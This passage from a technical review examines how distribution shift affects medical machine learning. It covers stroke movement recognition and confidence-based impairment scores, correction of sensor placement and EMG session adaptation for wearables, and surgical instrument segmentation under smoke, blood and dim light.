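| 35 patients, mild or moderate | 0.286 | 0.305 | 0.612 |
| Both groups | 0.287 | 0.297 | 0.604 |

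For mild and moderate patients, most of the extra error came from a mismatch between training and test data. Training on other patients instead of healthy people cut the error rate from 0.405 to 0.305, close to the 0.281 for healthy people. The patient-trained network also did about as well on healthy people as the healthy-trained one, probably because some patients in its training set had scores of up to 65 and moved almost normally, whereas nobody in the healthy group moved like a patient. The patient group was also more than twice as large, which may explain some of the patient-trained network's advantage.

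Training on milder patients reduced the error rate for severely impaired patients by a quarter, but it was still twice the rate for milder patients. None of the training groups included anyone with severe impairment, so the remaining gap could still come from distribution shift. It could also come from information loss, if a weak reach and a small adjustment of posture produce nearly the same signal. Training on severely impaired patients would help separate these explanations, but the dataset includes only eight such patients.

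Therapists need movement counts, which *PrimSeq* derives from its output sequences. For eight test patients, its average counts were between 86% and 99.6% of the true number, depending on the type of movement. Errors for individual patients can be larger, because overcounts and undercounts cancel in the average. For stabilizing, the mean error was 8%, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points across patients.

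*PrimSeq* also reports that recall did not vary with impairment, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between recall and Fugl-Meyer score was 0.54 (p = 0.171). With only eight patients, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.87, which is compatible with no relation or a strong one. None of the patients scored below 27. The share of false movements in the output tended to rise with impairment (p = 0.069), though one patient drove the trend. The figures for this share are also inconsistent, because the paper reports a range of 0.31 to 0.64 across patients but an overall rate of 0.166, and a pooled rate cannot be lower than every patient's own.

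### Benchmark scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have improved the scores on StrokeRehab only modestly. The table shows the best results from the 2022 paper and from two later systems. The edit score is 100 × (1 − number of edits ÷ length of the longer sequence), so higher is better.

| Best result | Video, edit score | Video, error rate | Sensors, edit score | Sensors, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
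| 2022 | 67.6 | 0.322 | 68.8 | 0.305 |
| 2025 | 70.1 | 0.299 | 69.4 | 0.306 |
| 2026 | 71.1 | 0.289 | 70.5 | 0.295 |

The 2025 row comes from *HRTR* and the 2026 row from *MMTA* (Helvaci, Huber and colleagues, 2026). Both systems are transformers, networks in which each moment of a recording draws on other moments through learned weights (attention). Many of the movements last less than a second, so if the weights are spread over a whole recording, the few moments around a transition get only a small share. *MMTA* therefore restricts attention to short overlapping windows and averages the results each moment receives from them. The best window was 200 time steps for video and 500 for sensors. With a window of 1,500 steps and less overlap, the edit score for video fell from 71.1 to 62.0.

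Even the lowest error rate is about fourteen times the human annotators' 0.021. Reaching had the lowest recall of the five movement types, at 52% from video and 59% from sensors. The two papers give identical figures for each movement type, to the second decimal, so the figures cannot show where the newer system improved. Neither paper breaks its results down by impairment. Both use the 2022 split, whose patient test set has only mild and moderate cases, so these scores are for the easier patients.

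Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can work on stroke videos without being trained on them. Li, Kamalakannan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for human motion understanding*, tested 15 such models on the StrokeRehab recordings. The easiest task was to identify which of nine activities a video showed from eight of its frames. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was right for 87.2% of videos of healthy people, and for 80.0%, 73.2% and 56.7% of videos of people with mild, moderate and severe impairment. Li and colleagues noticed that severely impaired patients sometimes performed an activity incompletely, so perhaps none of the eight frames showed a recognizable pose. If so, this is information loss, and more frames might recover some of it. Rewording the question, for example by replacing "comb" with "small rectangular object", raised the model's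 overall accuracy from 53.4% to 77.5%, an effect almost as large as that of severity.

The models were much worse at counting movements. Their counting errors were at least 65% of the true number of movements, compared with 63% for a baseline that generated plausible sequences without seeing the video. Li and colleagues then built a specialized procedure for two simple tasks, moving an object on a table and on a shelf. It reduced the error to 25–30% for healthy people and mildly impaired patients, but did worse for patients with moderate or severe impairment. The researchers consider errors below 10% unlikely to affect recovery.

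They also gave a model the Fugl-Meyer instructions and asked it to score the patients. Its predicted totals were nearly the same for every patient, and its errors were similar to those from answering 1 on every item. It once reported that a severely impaired patient had completed a shoulder movement when the patient had barely moved. All 15 models were open models from families released in 2024 and 2025, so these results do not show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

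### Confidence as a measure of impairment

Yu, Kaku and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying impairment and disease severity using AI models trained on healthy subjects*, used a network's failure on unfamiliar movement to measure impairment. They argued that a network trained only on healthy people should become less confident as a patient's movements depart from healthy ones. This approach avoids a shortage of data. They estimated that training a network to predict Fugl-Meyer scores directly would take at least hundreds of scored patients, and the largest public dataset has 51.

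They used recordings of 29 healthy people (nine more than the 2022 paper lists) and 51 stroke patients doing the nine StrokeRehab activities. A randomly chosen 25 of the healthy people formed the training group, which supplied more than six million labelled moments. The other four and all the patients formed the test group, with 20 mild, 23 moderate and 8 severe cases. Yu and colleagues named their measure the COBRA score, for "confidence-based characterization of anomalies", and computed it in four steps:

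1. Train a network on the healthy group to label each moment of a recording as one of the five movement types.
2. Run the network on a new person's recording. For each moment j it outputs five probabilities that add up to 1. The largest is the confidence, c_j, and the movement type it belongs to is the network's answer.
3. Keep only the moments that the network labelled as reaching, transporting or repositioning, because impairment mainly affects these. Call this set J.
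4. Average the confidence over J:

COBRA = (1 / |J|) · Σ c_j, summed over all j in J

For example, a healthy person with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 at three moments of movement would score 0.90, the average of the three, while a patient with 0.70, 0.55 and 0.55 would score 0.60. Real recordings have thousands of moments, and averaging over them matters because confidence at single moments varies so much that healthy people and patients overlap. Computing the score takes less than a minute and requires no expert labels for the new person.

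Across the 55 test people, COBRA scores correlated with Fugl-Meyer scores at 0.814 for sensors (95% confidence interval 0.700 to 0.888) and 0.736 for video (0.584 to 0.838). COBRA therefore accounts for about 66% of the variation in Fugl-Meyer scores with sensors and 54% with video. A different network design gave a correlation of 0.774 on the sensor data. Structured activities gave higher correlations than free ones such as combing hair or brushing teeth, where healthy people also differ from one another. With sensors, moving objects on a table gave a correlation of 0.849, higher than for all nine activities together.

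These figures come from comparing different people, so they don't show whether the score would track one patient's recovery from week to week, which is what a therapist would use it for.

### Other causes of low confidence

A model's confidence can fall whenever a recording differs from the training data. A new camera, dimmer light or a loosely strapped sensor could lower the confidence score of a patient whose movement had not changed. If the score fell by 0.005 for every Fugl-Meyer point lost, and a new camera lowered it by 0.05, the camera change would make the patient appear 10 points more impaired. If the patient had also improved by 10 points, the score would stay the same and the therapist would see no progress.

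Yu and colleagues found a case of this in their data. Some people did the table task with light objects and others with dark ones, which are harder to see on video. The dark objects lowered the score regardless of impairment, and the correlation for this task was only 0.615 from video. When the researchers analysed the groups separately, it rose to 0.756 for light objects and 0.679 for dark ones, although the interval for the dark group was wide (0.294 to 0.874). The sensors were unaffected because they cannot detect colour. Deliberately blurring the videos also lowered the scores, and analysing blurred and sharp videos separately corrected for this.

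Yu and colleagues also recomputed the score using only the moments that the network had labelled as idle or stabilizing. Its correlation with the Fugl-Meyer score was then low, and for video it was not statistically significant. This supports the idea that the score reflects movement, because if the more impaired patients had been filmed in worse light, confidence would probably have fallen in those moments too. The check does not rule out a nuisance that acts only during motion, such as motion blur.

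Separating the recordings by condition works only if the condition is known and varies among patients of similar severity. Yu and colleagues suggest finding unknown conditions by checking which factors correlate with average confidence, but this assumes that the factors are unrelated to impairment. In a hospital they often would be related, for example if the sickest patients are filmed in bed. The modified activities of the severely impaired patients cause the same problem, since a network trained on healthy people doing the standard versions might lose confidence because of the modifications alone. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that confounding factors can distort the score. They recommend a varied healthy training group and several activities, and leave automatic detection of confounders to future work.

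The recording conditions were also unusually uniform. Li and colleagues, who used the same patient cohort, note that it was recorded in a single rehabilitation gym with controlled lighting and standardized camera positions. The correlations therefore show how well the score works when other conditions hardly change. A clinic elsewhere would first have to recalibrate the score on healthy people recorded with its own equipment.

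Yu and colleagues also applied the method to magnetic resonance images of knees with osteoarthritis, which wears away cartilage. They trained a network on 44 healthy knees to label each point of the scan as thigh bone, shin bone, the cartilage of either, or background. The score was the network's average confidence over the points it labelled as cartilage. On 435 other knees, the score's correlation with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a severity scale from 0 to 4, was −0.644, so confidence tended to fall as the disease got worse. A different network design gave a correlation of only −0.429 on the same patients and scans. The score therefore depends partly on the network, and a hospital would need to check it against the grade again whenever it replaced or updated the network.

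### Why the question decides what is extraneous

In the notation used earlier, a system that counts movements has movement type as its label y and severity as part of the nuisance z. For the COBRA score, severity is y, and z includes the camera, the lighting and the colour of the objects. The recording x is the same in both cases, so the task determines which variable is the nuisance.

Whether severity is treated as a nuisance or as a measurement affects which remedies help. Training on patients cut the counting error, but it would probably also make the network more confident about impaired movement and so weaken the COBRA score. Instance normalization could also weaken the score, because it removes some of the difference between a patient and the healthy group. The correction that Li, Kawanabe and Kobler fitted to sleep recordings would be an especially poor choice for measuring impairment,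 since it adjusts each person's data partly to make the network's predictions more confident. A clinic that wanted both a movement count and an impairment score from one recording would probably do best with two networks, one trained on a wide range of patients for the count and one trained only on healthy people for the score.

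## Sensor position and recording session in wearable devices

A patient who wears a motion sensor at home takes it off to wash and may put it back upside down or on the other wrist, which changes the recording even though the patient moves as before. In the notation used earlier, z is now the way the person wears the device, which, unlike the person's identity, can change from one day to the next. Adaptive normalization can undo some of these changes, but it cannot undo others, however much data the sensor collects.

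### How the same movement produces a different signal

An inertial measurement unit contains an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes fixed to its case, and a gyroscope, which measures rotation about the same axes. The accelerometer also registers gravity, so when the device is at rest with one axis pointing straight up, that axis reads 1 g and the other two read 0.

If the wearer puts the sensor on rotated, gravity and movement appear on different axes or with the opposite sign. If the wearer moves it to the other wrist, it records a mirror image of the movement. The accelerometer signal then changes sign on one axis, and the gyroscope signal changes sign on the other two because mirroring reverses the direction of rotation. Which axes change depends on how the manufacturer laid them out. Devices also differ in their sensitivity (gain) and in the value they report when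 the true value is zero (offset). A sensor on the upper arm records a different motion from one on the wrist, and rearranging the axes cannot convert one signal into the other.

On the sensor axis that points up, the reading is 1 + s, where 1 is gravity and s is the signal from movement. Suppose s averages 0 over the recording and has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the wearer puts the sensor on upside down, the same movement gives −1 − s. Normalizing with the recording's own statistics subtracts the mean of −1 and divides by 0.2, which gives −s/0.2 instead of the s/0.2 the network was trained on. An upward push of 0.3 becomes −1.5 instead of 1.5. A standard deviation is never negative, so dividing by it cannot restore the sign.

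Normalization does correct a change of gain. A replacement sensor with twice the sensitivity reads 2 + 2s, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 2s/0.4 = s/0.2, the same value as in training. Normalization can therefore undo an offset or a positive scaling of each channel, but not a reversed sign or an exchange of axes.

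### Adapting a trained model to unlabelled data

Adaptive normalization is a form of test-time adaptation. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, define this as training a model only on the original data, then adjusting it to new, unlabelled data as it makes predictions. Ordinary domain adaptation needs examples from the new setting during training. Source-free adaptation doesn't need the original data at the new site, but it adapts to the whole new dataset before the model is used.

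Xiao and Snoek sort the methods by what they adjust: the model's weights, the inference step, the normalization, the input sample or the prompt. Several recur in tests on wearable sensors. Tent recomputes the normalization statistics and tunes the factor γ and offset β of each normalized filter to make the network's predictions more confident. SHOT retrains the layers that compute the features. T3A replaces the final classifier with prototypes, which are typical feature vectors for each class, and LAME changes only the output probabilities. None of these methods is designed to correct the axis on which the sensor measures gravity.

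### Undoing a turned or mirrored sensor

The direct remedy is to correct the input before it reaches the network. Tang (2026), in *REFIT*, built a procedure that does this without labels and without changing the network's weights. It treats each sensor unit separately and has three stages:

1. Recognise the change. REFIT computes 45 statistics of the wearer's data, such as the mean of each channel and the correlations between channels, and compares them with those of the training group. If they lie within the usual range, it leaves the input alone. Otherwise it tries six kinds of change (rotation, reflection, exchanged channels, flipped signs, gain and offset). It fits each kind on a random half of the data, measures how much of the mismatch the fit removes on the other half, and picks the kind that removes most, with a preference for simpler ones when the results are close.
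2. Fix it. REFIT applies the best correction of that kind and then recomputes the normalization statistics. For rotations there are 24 candidates, because a box-shaped sensor can rest on any of six faces and point in any of four directions.
3. Test the fix. REFIT estimates the corrected network's accuracy from its confidence. On labelled data from the training group, it chooses a confidence threshold such that the share of windows above it equals the network's accuracy. For a new wearer, the share of windows above that threshold is the estimated accuracy. If it is too low, the device prompts the wearer to put the sensor back in place.

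When the kind of change is already known, REFIT can skip the first stage and choose the correction Q that minimizes

D(Q) = |Qm′ − m|² / |m|² + |QA′Qᵀ − A|² / |A|² + |QG′Qᵀ − G|² / |G|²

where m is the mean acceleration in training, A and G are the covariances of the accelerometer and gyroscope (how strongly their axes vary, alone and together), and the primes mark the new wearer's values. For the upside-down sensor, m is (0, 0, 1) and m′ is (0, 0, −1). Leaving the data alone gives a first term of 4, and a half-turn gives 0. Several half-turns put gravity back in place, and the covariances decide between them.

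Tang injected each kind of change into recordings from 133 people in nine datasets and tested a network that used one sensor unit. The table gives the network's accuracy in per cent.

| Injected change | No correction | Recomputed normalization statistics | REFIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| Gain | 39.8 | 80.1 | 85.8 |
| Offset | 33.7 | 86.0 | 86.1 |
| Rotation | 19.6 | 34.3 | 71.4 |
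| Reflection | 38.0 | 46.7 | 83.8 |
| Exchanged channels | 18.3 | 40.8 | 77.5 |
| Flipped signs | 40.6 | 57.5 | 67.5 |

As in the worked example, new statistics alone repaired gains and offsets almost completely but left rotations and reflections mostly unrepaired. REFIT identified the change correctly, or left an unmoved sensor alone, in 74.9% of cases. A simpler rule tried every correction and kept the one that made the network most confident. It was right in 46.4% of cases and applied a correction to 65.3% of unmoved sensors, so confidence alone is a poor guide to how someone is wearing a sensor.

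Real changes of placement are harder to study because no public dataset records people before and after they move a sensor to the other wrist. Tang therefore trained on a sensor from one side of the body and tested on the matching sensor from the other side of a new person. Across five datasets, accuracy was 44.2% without correction, 50.3% with SHOT (the best of the other adaptation methods) and 70.5% with REFIT. On the one dataset whose device had a different axis layout, the fixed mirroring that suited the other four lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 36.3%, while REFIT raised it to 58.5%.

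For sensors that people took off and put back, the main evidence is REALDISP, in which 15 people with usable recordings each put on three of their nine sensors without guidance. For people absent from training, accuracy was 54.7% without correction, 80.8% with recomputed statistics, 82.7% with SHOT and 95.5% with REFIT. In this test, REFIT was given the information that the change was a rotation, and the network used all nine sensors. With one sensor and without that information, REFIT reached 80.2%, compared with 69.5% for recomputed statistics and 73.6% for SHOT. I expect conditions in a clinic to be closer to this harder test.

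REFIT's 24 candidate rotations suit a sensor on a strap. In simulations on eight datasets with 116 people, its accuracy was 86.1% when the sensor was within 20 degrees of one of those orientations, compared with 88.3% for sensors that had not moved. When the sensor could be at any angle, accuracy was 64.0%, because the nearest candidate was typically still off by about 42 degrees.

REFIT recovered only 1.4% of sensor moves to another part of the body, and none of the 27 cases in REALDISP where experimenters had deliberately displaced the sensors. Its third stage is meant to catch such failures by estimating the network's accuracy after the correction. This estimate separated successful from failed corrections with an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.686 when computed before the correction. A rule that accepted a correction when the estimate was within 10 points of the network's usual accuracy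 kept 85.2% of the successful corrections and rejected 95.2% of the failed ones.

The method cannot distinguish a turned sensor from a person who moves very differently from the training group, which matters for patients. For 18 of the 116 people in the simulations, it rotated the data even though the sensor had not moved, and accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 49 points for nine of them. All these recordings come from volunteers performing scripted activities, and Tang notes that nobody has measured how the method behaves in daily life, where people mostly sit or lie. A patient in bed could be a particular problem, because gravity then acts along a different axis of a chest sensor, much as if somebody had turned the sensor by 90 degrees.

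### A new recording session with muscle signals

Some wearable devices record muscle activity instead of movement. Surface electromyography (EMG) measures the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin, and a network can use this signal to infer a person's intended grip and control a prosthetic hand. Each time the wearer takes the electrodes off and puts them back on, the electrodes sit over slightly different muscle, and the skin may be drier or the elbow at a different angle.

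Touko, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition*, measured how error rates change between recording sessions, using data from ten healthy volunteers in the public NinaPro DB6 dataset. Each volunteer performed seven grips in two sessions a day for five days. The researchers trained a small network on the first five sessions and tested it on the last five. Excluding rest periods, its error rate was 14.9% on unseen data from the training sessions and 43.4% on the later sessions.

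Their lightest remedy blends stored and new normalization statistics:

μ_use = (1 − α) · μ_stored + α · μ_new

σ²_use = (1 − α) · σ²_stored + α · σ²_new

The mixing coefficient α runs from 0, which keeps the frozen statistics, to 1, which replaces them. The best value depends on how much data the device has collected. After two or four repetitions of a grip, a large α could increase the error, because so few repetitions cover only some of the seven grips and their mean partly reflects which grips those were. After seven or fourteen, a large α helped. Touko and colleagues therefore let it grow with the data:

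α(t) = min(1, r · t / N)

where t is the number of readings so far, N is the number expected in the session and r sets the speed. With N = 1,000 and r = 2, α is 0.2 after 100 readings and reaches 1 after 500. If the stored mean is 10 and the new one 16, the network uses 11.2 at the first of those points and 16 at the second. The fastest setting made the error rate oscillate as the blend followed short-term noise.

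Blending cut the error rate on later sessions from 43.4% to 31.1%. The paper's headline accuracy of 82% includes periods of rest, which are usually easier to recognise. With rest included, the unadapted network scored 74.3%. Retraining a small set of weights on a few labelled repetitions from the new session brought the error rate down to 22.2%, and preparing the network beforehand for this quick retraining brought it to 19.7%.

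Adapting to one session made the network worse on the others. With only a tenth of a repetition of data, blending hardly improved accuracy on the current session and lowered it on the others by 9 points. Touko and colleagues prevented this by replaying stored training examples. They updated a few weights to match the distribution of features seen in training, while penalizing changes to the network's outputs on the stored examples. With a tenth of a repetition, accuracy rose by 9 points on the current session and 1 point on the others. With 21 repetitions, it rose by 12 and 3 points. A simpler way to avoid losing accuracy on other sessions is to restore the device's original settings whenever the wearer takes it off, but the device has to detect when that happens.

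Odeyemi and Zhang (2026), in *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding*, gained much less from adaptation on the same ten volunteers. They trained a different network on one session and tested it on another day, and its macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) fell from 0.978 to 0.688. Recomputing the batch normalization statistics throughout the early layers then reduced the score from 0.676 to 0.034, because the network predicted the same class for every input. They attribute this to the network processing every electrode in turn with the same layers, so that each batch mixes electrodes with different signal strengths. That may not be the whole cause, since the training batches presumably mixed them too. Shifting and scaling only the final features to match the training session improved the score for all ten volunteers, but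 by only 0.029 on average, about as much as using one labelled repetition, which takes under half a minute.

### Successive windows that resemble each other

Most adaptation methods come from image recognition, where researchers shuffle the test images so that each batch contains a mixture of classes. A sensor delivers its windows in chronological order, so neighbouring examples depend on each other. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes this temporal correlation from slower drift in conditions such as lighting, and a stream can have either without the other.

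*Temporal Structure Matters for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation in Wearable Human Activity Recognition* (Zhou, Xie and Jie, 2026) tests adaptation on two datasets of everyday activity, neither of them a patient study. HARTH has data from thigh and lower-back sensors on 31 people, and CAPTURE-24 has data from wrist sensors on 151. Methods that adapt in batches received 32 windows at a time, which is about half a minute of HARTH or more than five minutes of CAPTURE-24. Such a batch usually contains only one or two activities.

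When a batch contains few activities, its mean reflects the activity more than the person, which is the class-mix weakness of adaptive normalization. Methods that reward confident predictions can drift towards predicting one class for every input, as Tent did in Odeyemi and Zhang's experiments until they added a term that favours varied predictions. Methods that learn by contrasting activities have few examples to compare, and they train on their own mistaken labels.

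Seven of the eight existing methods scored below the unadapted network on CAPTURE-24, and four did on HARTH. One of those four was NOTE, which Gong and colleagues had designed for correlated streams and which lost 11 points on HARTH. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the test with the windows shuffled to find out how much of the effect was due to their order. The table shows macro-F1 in per cent.

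| Method | HARTH, in order | HARTH, shuffled | CAPTURE-24, in order | CAPTURE-24, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.9 | 66.9 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| ACCUP | 23.7 | 29.2 | 18.4 | 23.5 |
| COA-HAR | 47.2 | 63.3 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| OATTA | 71.1 | 71.0 | 44.6 | 43.0 |
| SIGHT | 76.7 | 75.1 | 48.8 | 44.9 |

Shuffling the data stream improved ACCUP and COA-HAR, which both use contrastive learning, but they still performed worse than the unadapted network. OATTA learns which activities tend to follow one another. SIGHT, proposed by Zhou and colleagues, uses the fact that people usually continue their current activity.

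SIGHT keeps a prototype for each activity. From its last prediction it computes the features it would expect if the activity continued, and it measures how far the actual features depart from them. This gives a surprise score λ between 0 and 1. The method then forms a prior π for the current window and combines it with the network's own probabilities p:

π = (1 − λ) · q_previous + λ · ρ

q = p · π, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

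Here q_previous is the last prediction, and ρ is larger for activities whose prototypes lie in the direction the features moved, weighted by how often each activity has occurred. Suppose the last prediction was 90% walking and 10% standing, the network now gives 45% and 55%, and ρ is 20% and 80%. With a λ of 0.1, the result is 80% walking, so one uncertain window does not change the predicted activity. With a λ of 0.6, the result is 57% standing. The calculation adds about half a millisecond per window and needs no retraining.

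The shuffled results qualify the paper's claim about temporal structure. On HARTH, SIGHT kept 8.2 of its 9.8 points of improvement after shuffling, so most of the gain came from other parts of the method, such as the updated prototypes. On CAPTURE-24, it kept less than half of its improvement. Zhou and colleagues expect SIGHT to have a smaller advantage when activities change very abruptly. That would apply to the brief movements in StrokeRehab.

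Other remedies change the normalization. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) found that networks adapted more stably with group or layer normalization, which compute statistics within each example, not across the batch. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) divides a mixed stream into parts and normalizes each separately. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes methods that keep running averages across batches, including one that starts from an estimate for each example. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) fixes a target position for every class before any new data arrive, keeps one stored input per predicted class, and resets the network when its predictions on those inputs collapse. This method had the highest average accuracy on damaged photographs in all sixteen settings tested, but it was not tested on sensor data.

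The order of the data also affects REFIT. On one dataset, 256 windows drawn at random from a person's recording gave 85.1% accuracy, while 256 consecutive windows, about 21 minutes, gave 50.1%. Tang suggests that a device should collect windows over the varied activities of a day before attempting a correction.

### Tests on patients

Little of this evidence comes from the people who would use the devices. *Intact-to-Amputee Transfer in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding* (2026) cites a review of 1,077 muscle-signal studies, of which 656 studied able-bodied people and 162 amputees. An amputation shortens the forearm and removes or moves muscles, and the person cannot see or feel the intended movement. In the paper's experiments, transfer to an amputee failed completely without labelled data from that person. With a few labelled repetitions, training on 40 able-bodied people worked better than training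 on ten other amputees.

In *ReactEMG Stroke*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three people with chronic stroke who wore an eight-electrode armband and tried to open and close the affected hand. They took a network trained on more than 650 able-bodied people and retrained it for each patient on about five minutes of labelled attempts. They then tested it under changed conditions: later in the session, with the arm held off the table, with the armband turned by about 15 degrees, and with a powered brace moving the hand.

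Without any data from the patient, the network labelled 60% of moments correctly but handled only 13% of changes of intention correctly. A change counted as correct only if the network switched promptly and then held the new label without error. Training from scratch on the patient's data alone raised these figures to 69% and 42%, and retraining the network first trained on able-bodied people raised them to 78% and 61%. The most impaired patient had the lowest scores and needed more labelled data to improve. Wang and colleagues average their results over all the test conditions, so the effect of the turned armband alone is unknown.

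## Smoke, blood and dim light in robotic surgery video

Smoke, blood and dim light can destroy information in a surgical video, whereas turning a sensor upside down changes its signal but keeps the information. They can also make the video differ from the training data, and you can't tell from a lower score which effect caused it. An experiment that separates the two effects used recordings from SegSTRONG-C, a public competition in 2024. The task was to mark every pixel belonging to a robot's instruments, which software needs to track them or to place guidance on the surgeon's screen. Networks trained on clean video scored 4 to 29 points lower in the three conditions (a point is 0.01 on the Dice scale).

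### Why ordinary footage cannot isolate smoke

Surgical smoke appears when an energised instrument, such as a cautery hook, heats tissue. Smoky frames therefore show the hook more often than clear frames do, come from the steps in which surgeons cut and seal, and tend to contain more blood. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) describes a robot that treats an injured spleen. The robot's tool-tracking network failed mainly on the cautery hook during coagulation, when there was smoke, electrical arcing and pooled blood around the tool. Because these occurred together, nobody can tell from such footage how much each contributed to the failures.

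Comparing a network's scores on smoky and clear frames can misstate the effect of smoke, because the two groups may show different instruments. Suppose a network scores 0.80 on the thin hook and 0.95 on a grasper, with or without smoke. If the hook is the instrument in 90% of smoky frames and 30% of clear ones, and the grasper in the rest, the network averages 0.815 on smoky frames and 0.905 on clear ones. A developer might blame smoke for this nine-point gap, which comes entirely from the choice of instrument. Comparing only frames with the hook would remove that error, but the tissue, the bleeding and the step of the operation would still differ.

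The shape of the smoke depends on what the tool is doing. *Rethinking Surgical Smoke* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the local, directional plume seen early in a cauterization from the directionless haze that forms after the smoke hits the walls of the cavity. In real footage the plume starts near the tip of an active instrument, so a network could learn to use it as a clue to where the instrument is.

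Pairing frames from the same moment of an operation allows a fairer comparison of video with and without smoke. *Self-Supervised Video Desmoking for Laparoscopic Surgery* (2024) used videos of 40 patients and paired the frame just before surgeons switched on an energy device with the smoky frames that followed, which gave 486 clips. The pairs still differ in more than smoke, because the instrument keeps moving after the first frame and the heat changes the tissue.

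### Repeating one motion under different conditions

A robot can repeat a movement far more exactly than a surgeon can. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CaRTS*, used this to build what they call counterfactual data, meaning pictures of the same scene that differ in one chosen condition. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *SegSTRONG-C*, refined the procedure for the competition, using the research version of the da Vinci robot:

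1. An operator steers two instrument arms through free space in front of animal tissue for 30 seconds while the system records the joint positions.
2. The robot repeats the motion against a black background, where the instruments are the only thing that stands out. Software extracts a rough outline and passes it to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large pretrained network that outlines whatever object a user indicates. Two annotators check the masks, and people correct the failures.
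3. The robot repeats the motion in front of the clean tissue.
4. The robot repeats it again with a different kind of tissue behind the instruments, with fog from a fog machine, with fake blood, and with the camera light turned down.

The arms follow the same path each time, so the masks from the black run fit all the others. In the earlier notation, the mask y stays fixed while the experimenters set the condition z by hand, so z cannot depend on the instrument or on the step of the operation. The masks also cover parts of an instrument that blood hides in a later run, so a network must infer these hidden parts to score well on bloody video.

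The dataset has 17 such sequences. Each has 600 frames per condition, 300 from each of two side-by-side cameras recording at ten frames a second. The organisers gave participants 11 clean sequences (6,600 frames) for training and three more, in clean and changed-background versions, for validation. They kept back three test sequences with smoke, blood and dim light. The training sequences cover five arrangements of camera and robot, the validation sequences use a sixth, and the test sequences use a seventh.

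### Networks trained on clean video

The table gives Dice scores on the test sequences. The organisers trained the first four networks on clean video, with random alterations of the training images, and averaged the scores from five training runs. UNet++ and nnU-Net are convolutional networks, and SegFormer and Mask2Former are transformers. The organisers used SAM 2 and SAM 3, later versions of the Segment Anything Model, without further training.

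| Network | Clean | Changed background | Blood | Smoke | Dim light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++ | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.931 | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| nnU-Net | 0.970 | 0.945 | 0.752 | 0.884 | 0.678 |
| Mask2Former | 0.958 | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.867 | 0.741 |
| SegFormer | 0.935 | 0.903 | 0.710 | 0.812 | 0.797 |
| SAM 2, clicks | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.858 | 0.730 | 0.463 |
| SAM 3, clicks | 0.900 | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.576 |
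| SAM 3, text | 0.613 | 0.445 | 0.512 | 0.405 | 0.002 |

UNet++ and nnU-Net are indistinguishable on clean video but 18 points apart on video with blood, so their clean scores are little help in choosing between them. The four trained networks lost only two to four points when the tissue changed, probably because the instruments look the same in front of any tissue. In smoke, the networks sometimes marked translucent white patches as instruments. They missed parts of instruments that were covered in blood, and they made both kinds of mistake in dim light. The sizes of the drops are uncertain, since UNet++'s scores on blood and on smoke each had a standard deviation of almost four points over the five runs.

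For each sequence, the organisers gave SAM 2 and SAM 3 ten clicks sampled from the correct mask, five on the instruments and five off them. The other networks did not get this help, and in an operating theatre a person would have to make the clicks. When the organisers replaced the clicks with a written description of the instruments, SAM 3's score fell to 0.613 on clean video, and it found almost nothing in dim light.

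Shen, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Non-adversarial Robustness of the Segment Anything Model 2*, had earlier reported that SAM 2 could match or beat networks trained specifically for the task. They compared clicks on every frame with clicks only on the first of 300 frames, after which the model has to follow the instruments from memory. Clicking only on the first frame worked better in every condition except dim light. With this setup, SAM 2 scored 0.863 on blood and 0.866 on smoke, while their U-Net (an older relative of UNet++) scored 0.705 and 0.660. But UNet++ in the table above scores 0.931 and 0.866, so most of SAM 2's advantage came from a weak baseline. SAM 2's own smoke score also differs between the two tests, at 0.866 in this one and 0.730 in the other. Random choice of clicks changed the organisers' scores by only about 0.002, so it cannot explain the difference,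 but a different release or size of the model might.

### Separating shift from lost information

To measure how much of each performance drop came from distribution shift, the organisers retrained UNet++ and Mask2Former on video from the test condition, and then on video from all conditions together. They could do this because they had recorded every sequence under every condition.

| Network and training video | Clean | Blood | Smoke | Dim light |
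|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++, clean only | 0.970 | 0.931 | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| UNet++, tested condition only | – | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.940 |
| UNet++, all conditions | 0.969 | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.941 |
| Mask2Former, clean only | 0.958 | 0.750 | 0.867 | 0.741 |
| Mask2Former, tested condition only | – | 0.932 | 0.947 | 0.865 |
| Mask2Former, all conditions | 0.956 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.910 |

Training UNet++ on images with smoke or blood brought its score back to within half a point of the clean 0.970. The loss in those conditions therefore came almost entirely from distribution shift, and the images still contained nearly all the information needed for segmentation. These scores also show that the robot repeated its motion accurately, since masks from the black run would not fit the smoky video so well if the arms had moved differently.

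In dim light, UNet++ lost 18.8 points after training on clean video and 3.0 after training on dim video. About five sixths of the loss therefore came from the shift between training and test video, and the rest probably came from information lost in the dim light. The loss looks larger along the edges of the instruments. The organisers also measured the share of the network's outline and the correct outline that lies within five pixels of the other, in pictures of 480 by 270 pixels. After training on dim video, UNet++ scored 0.886 on this measure, compared with 0.980 on clean video.

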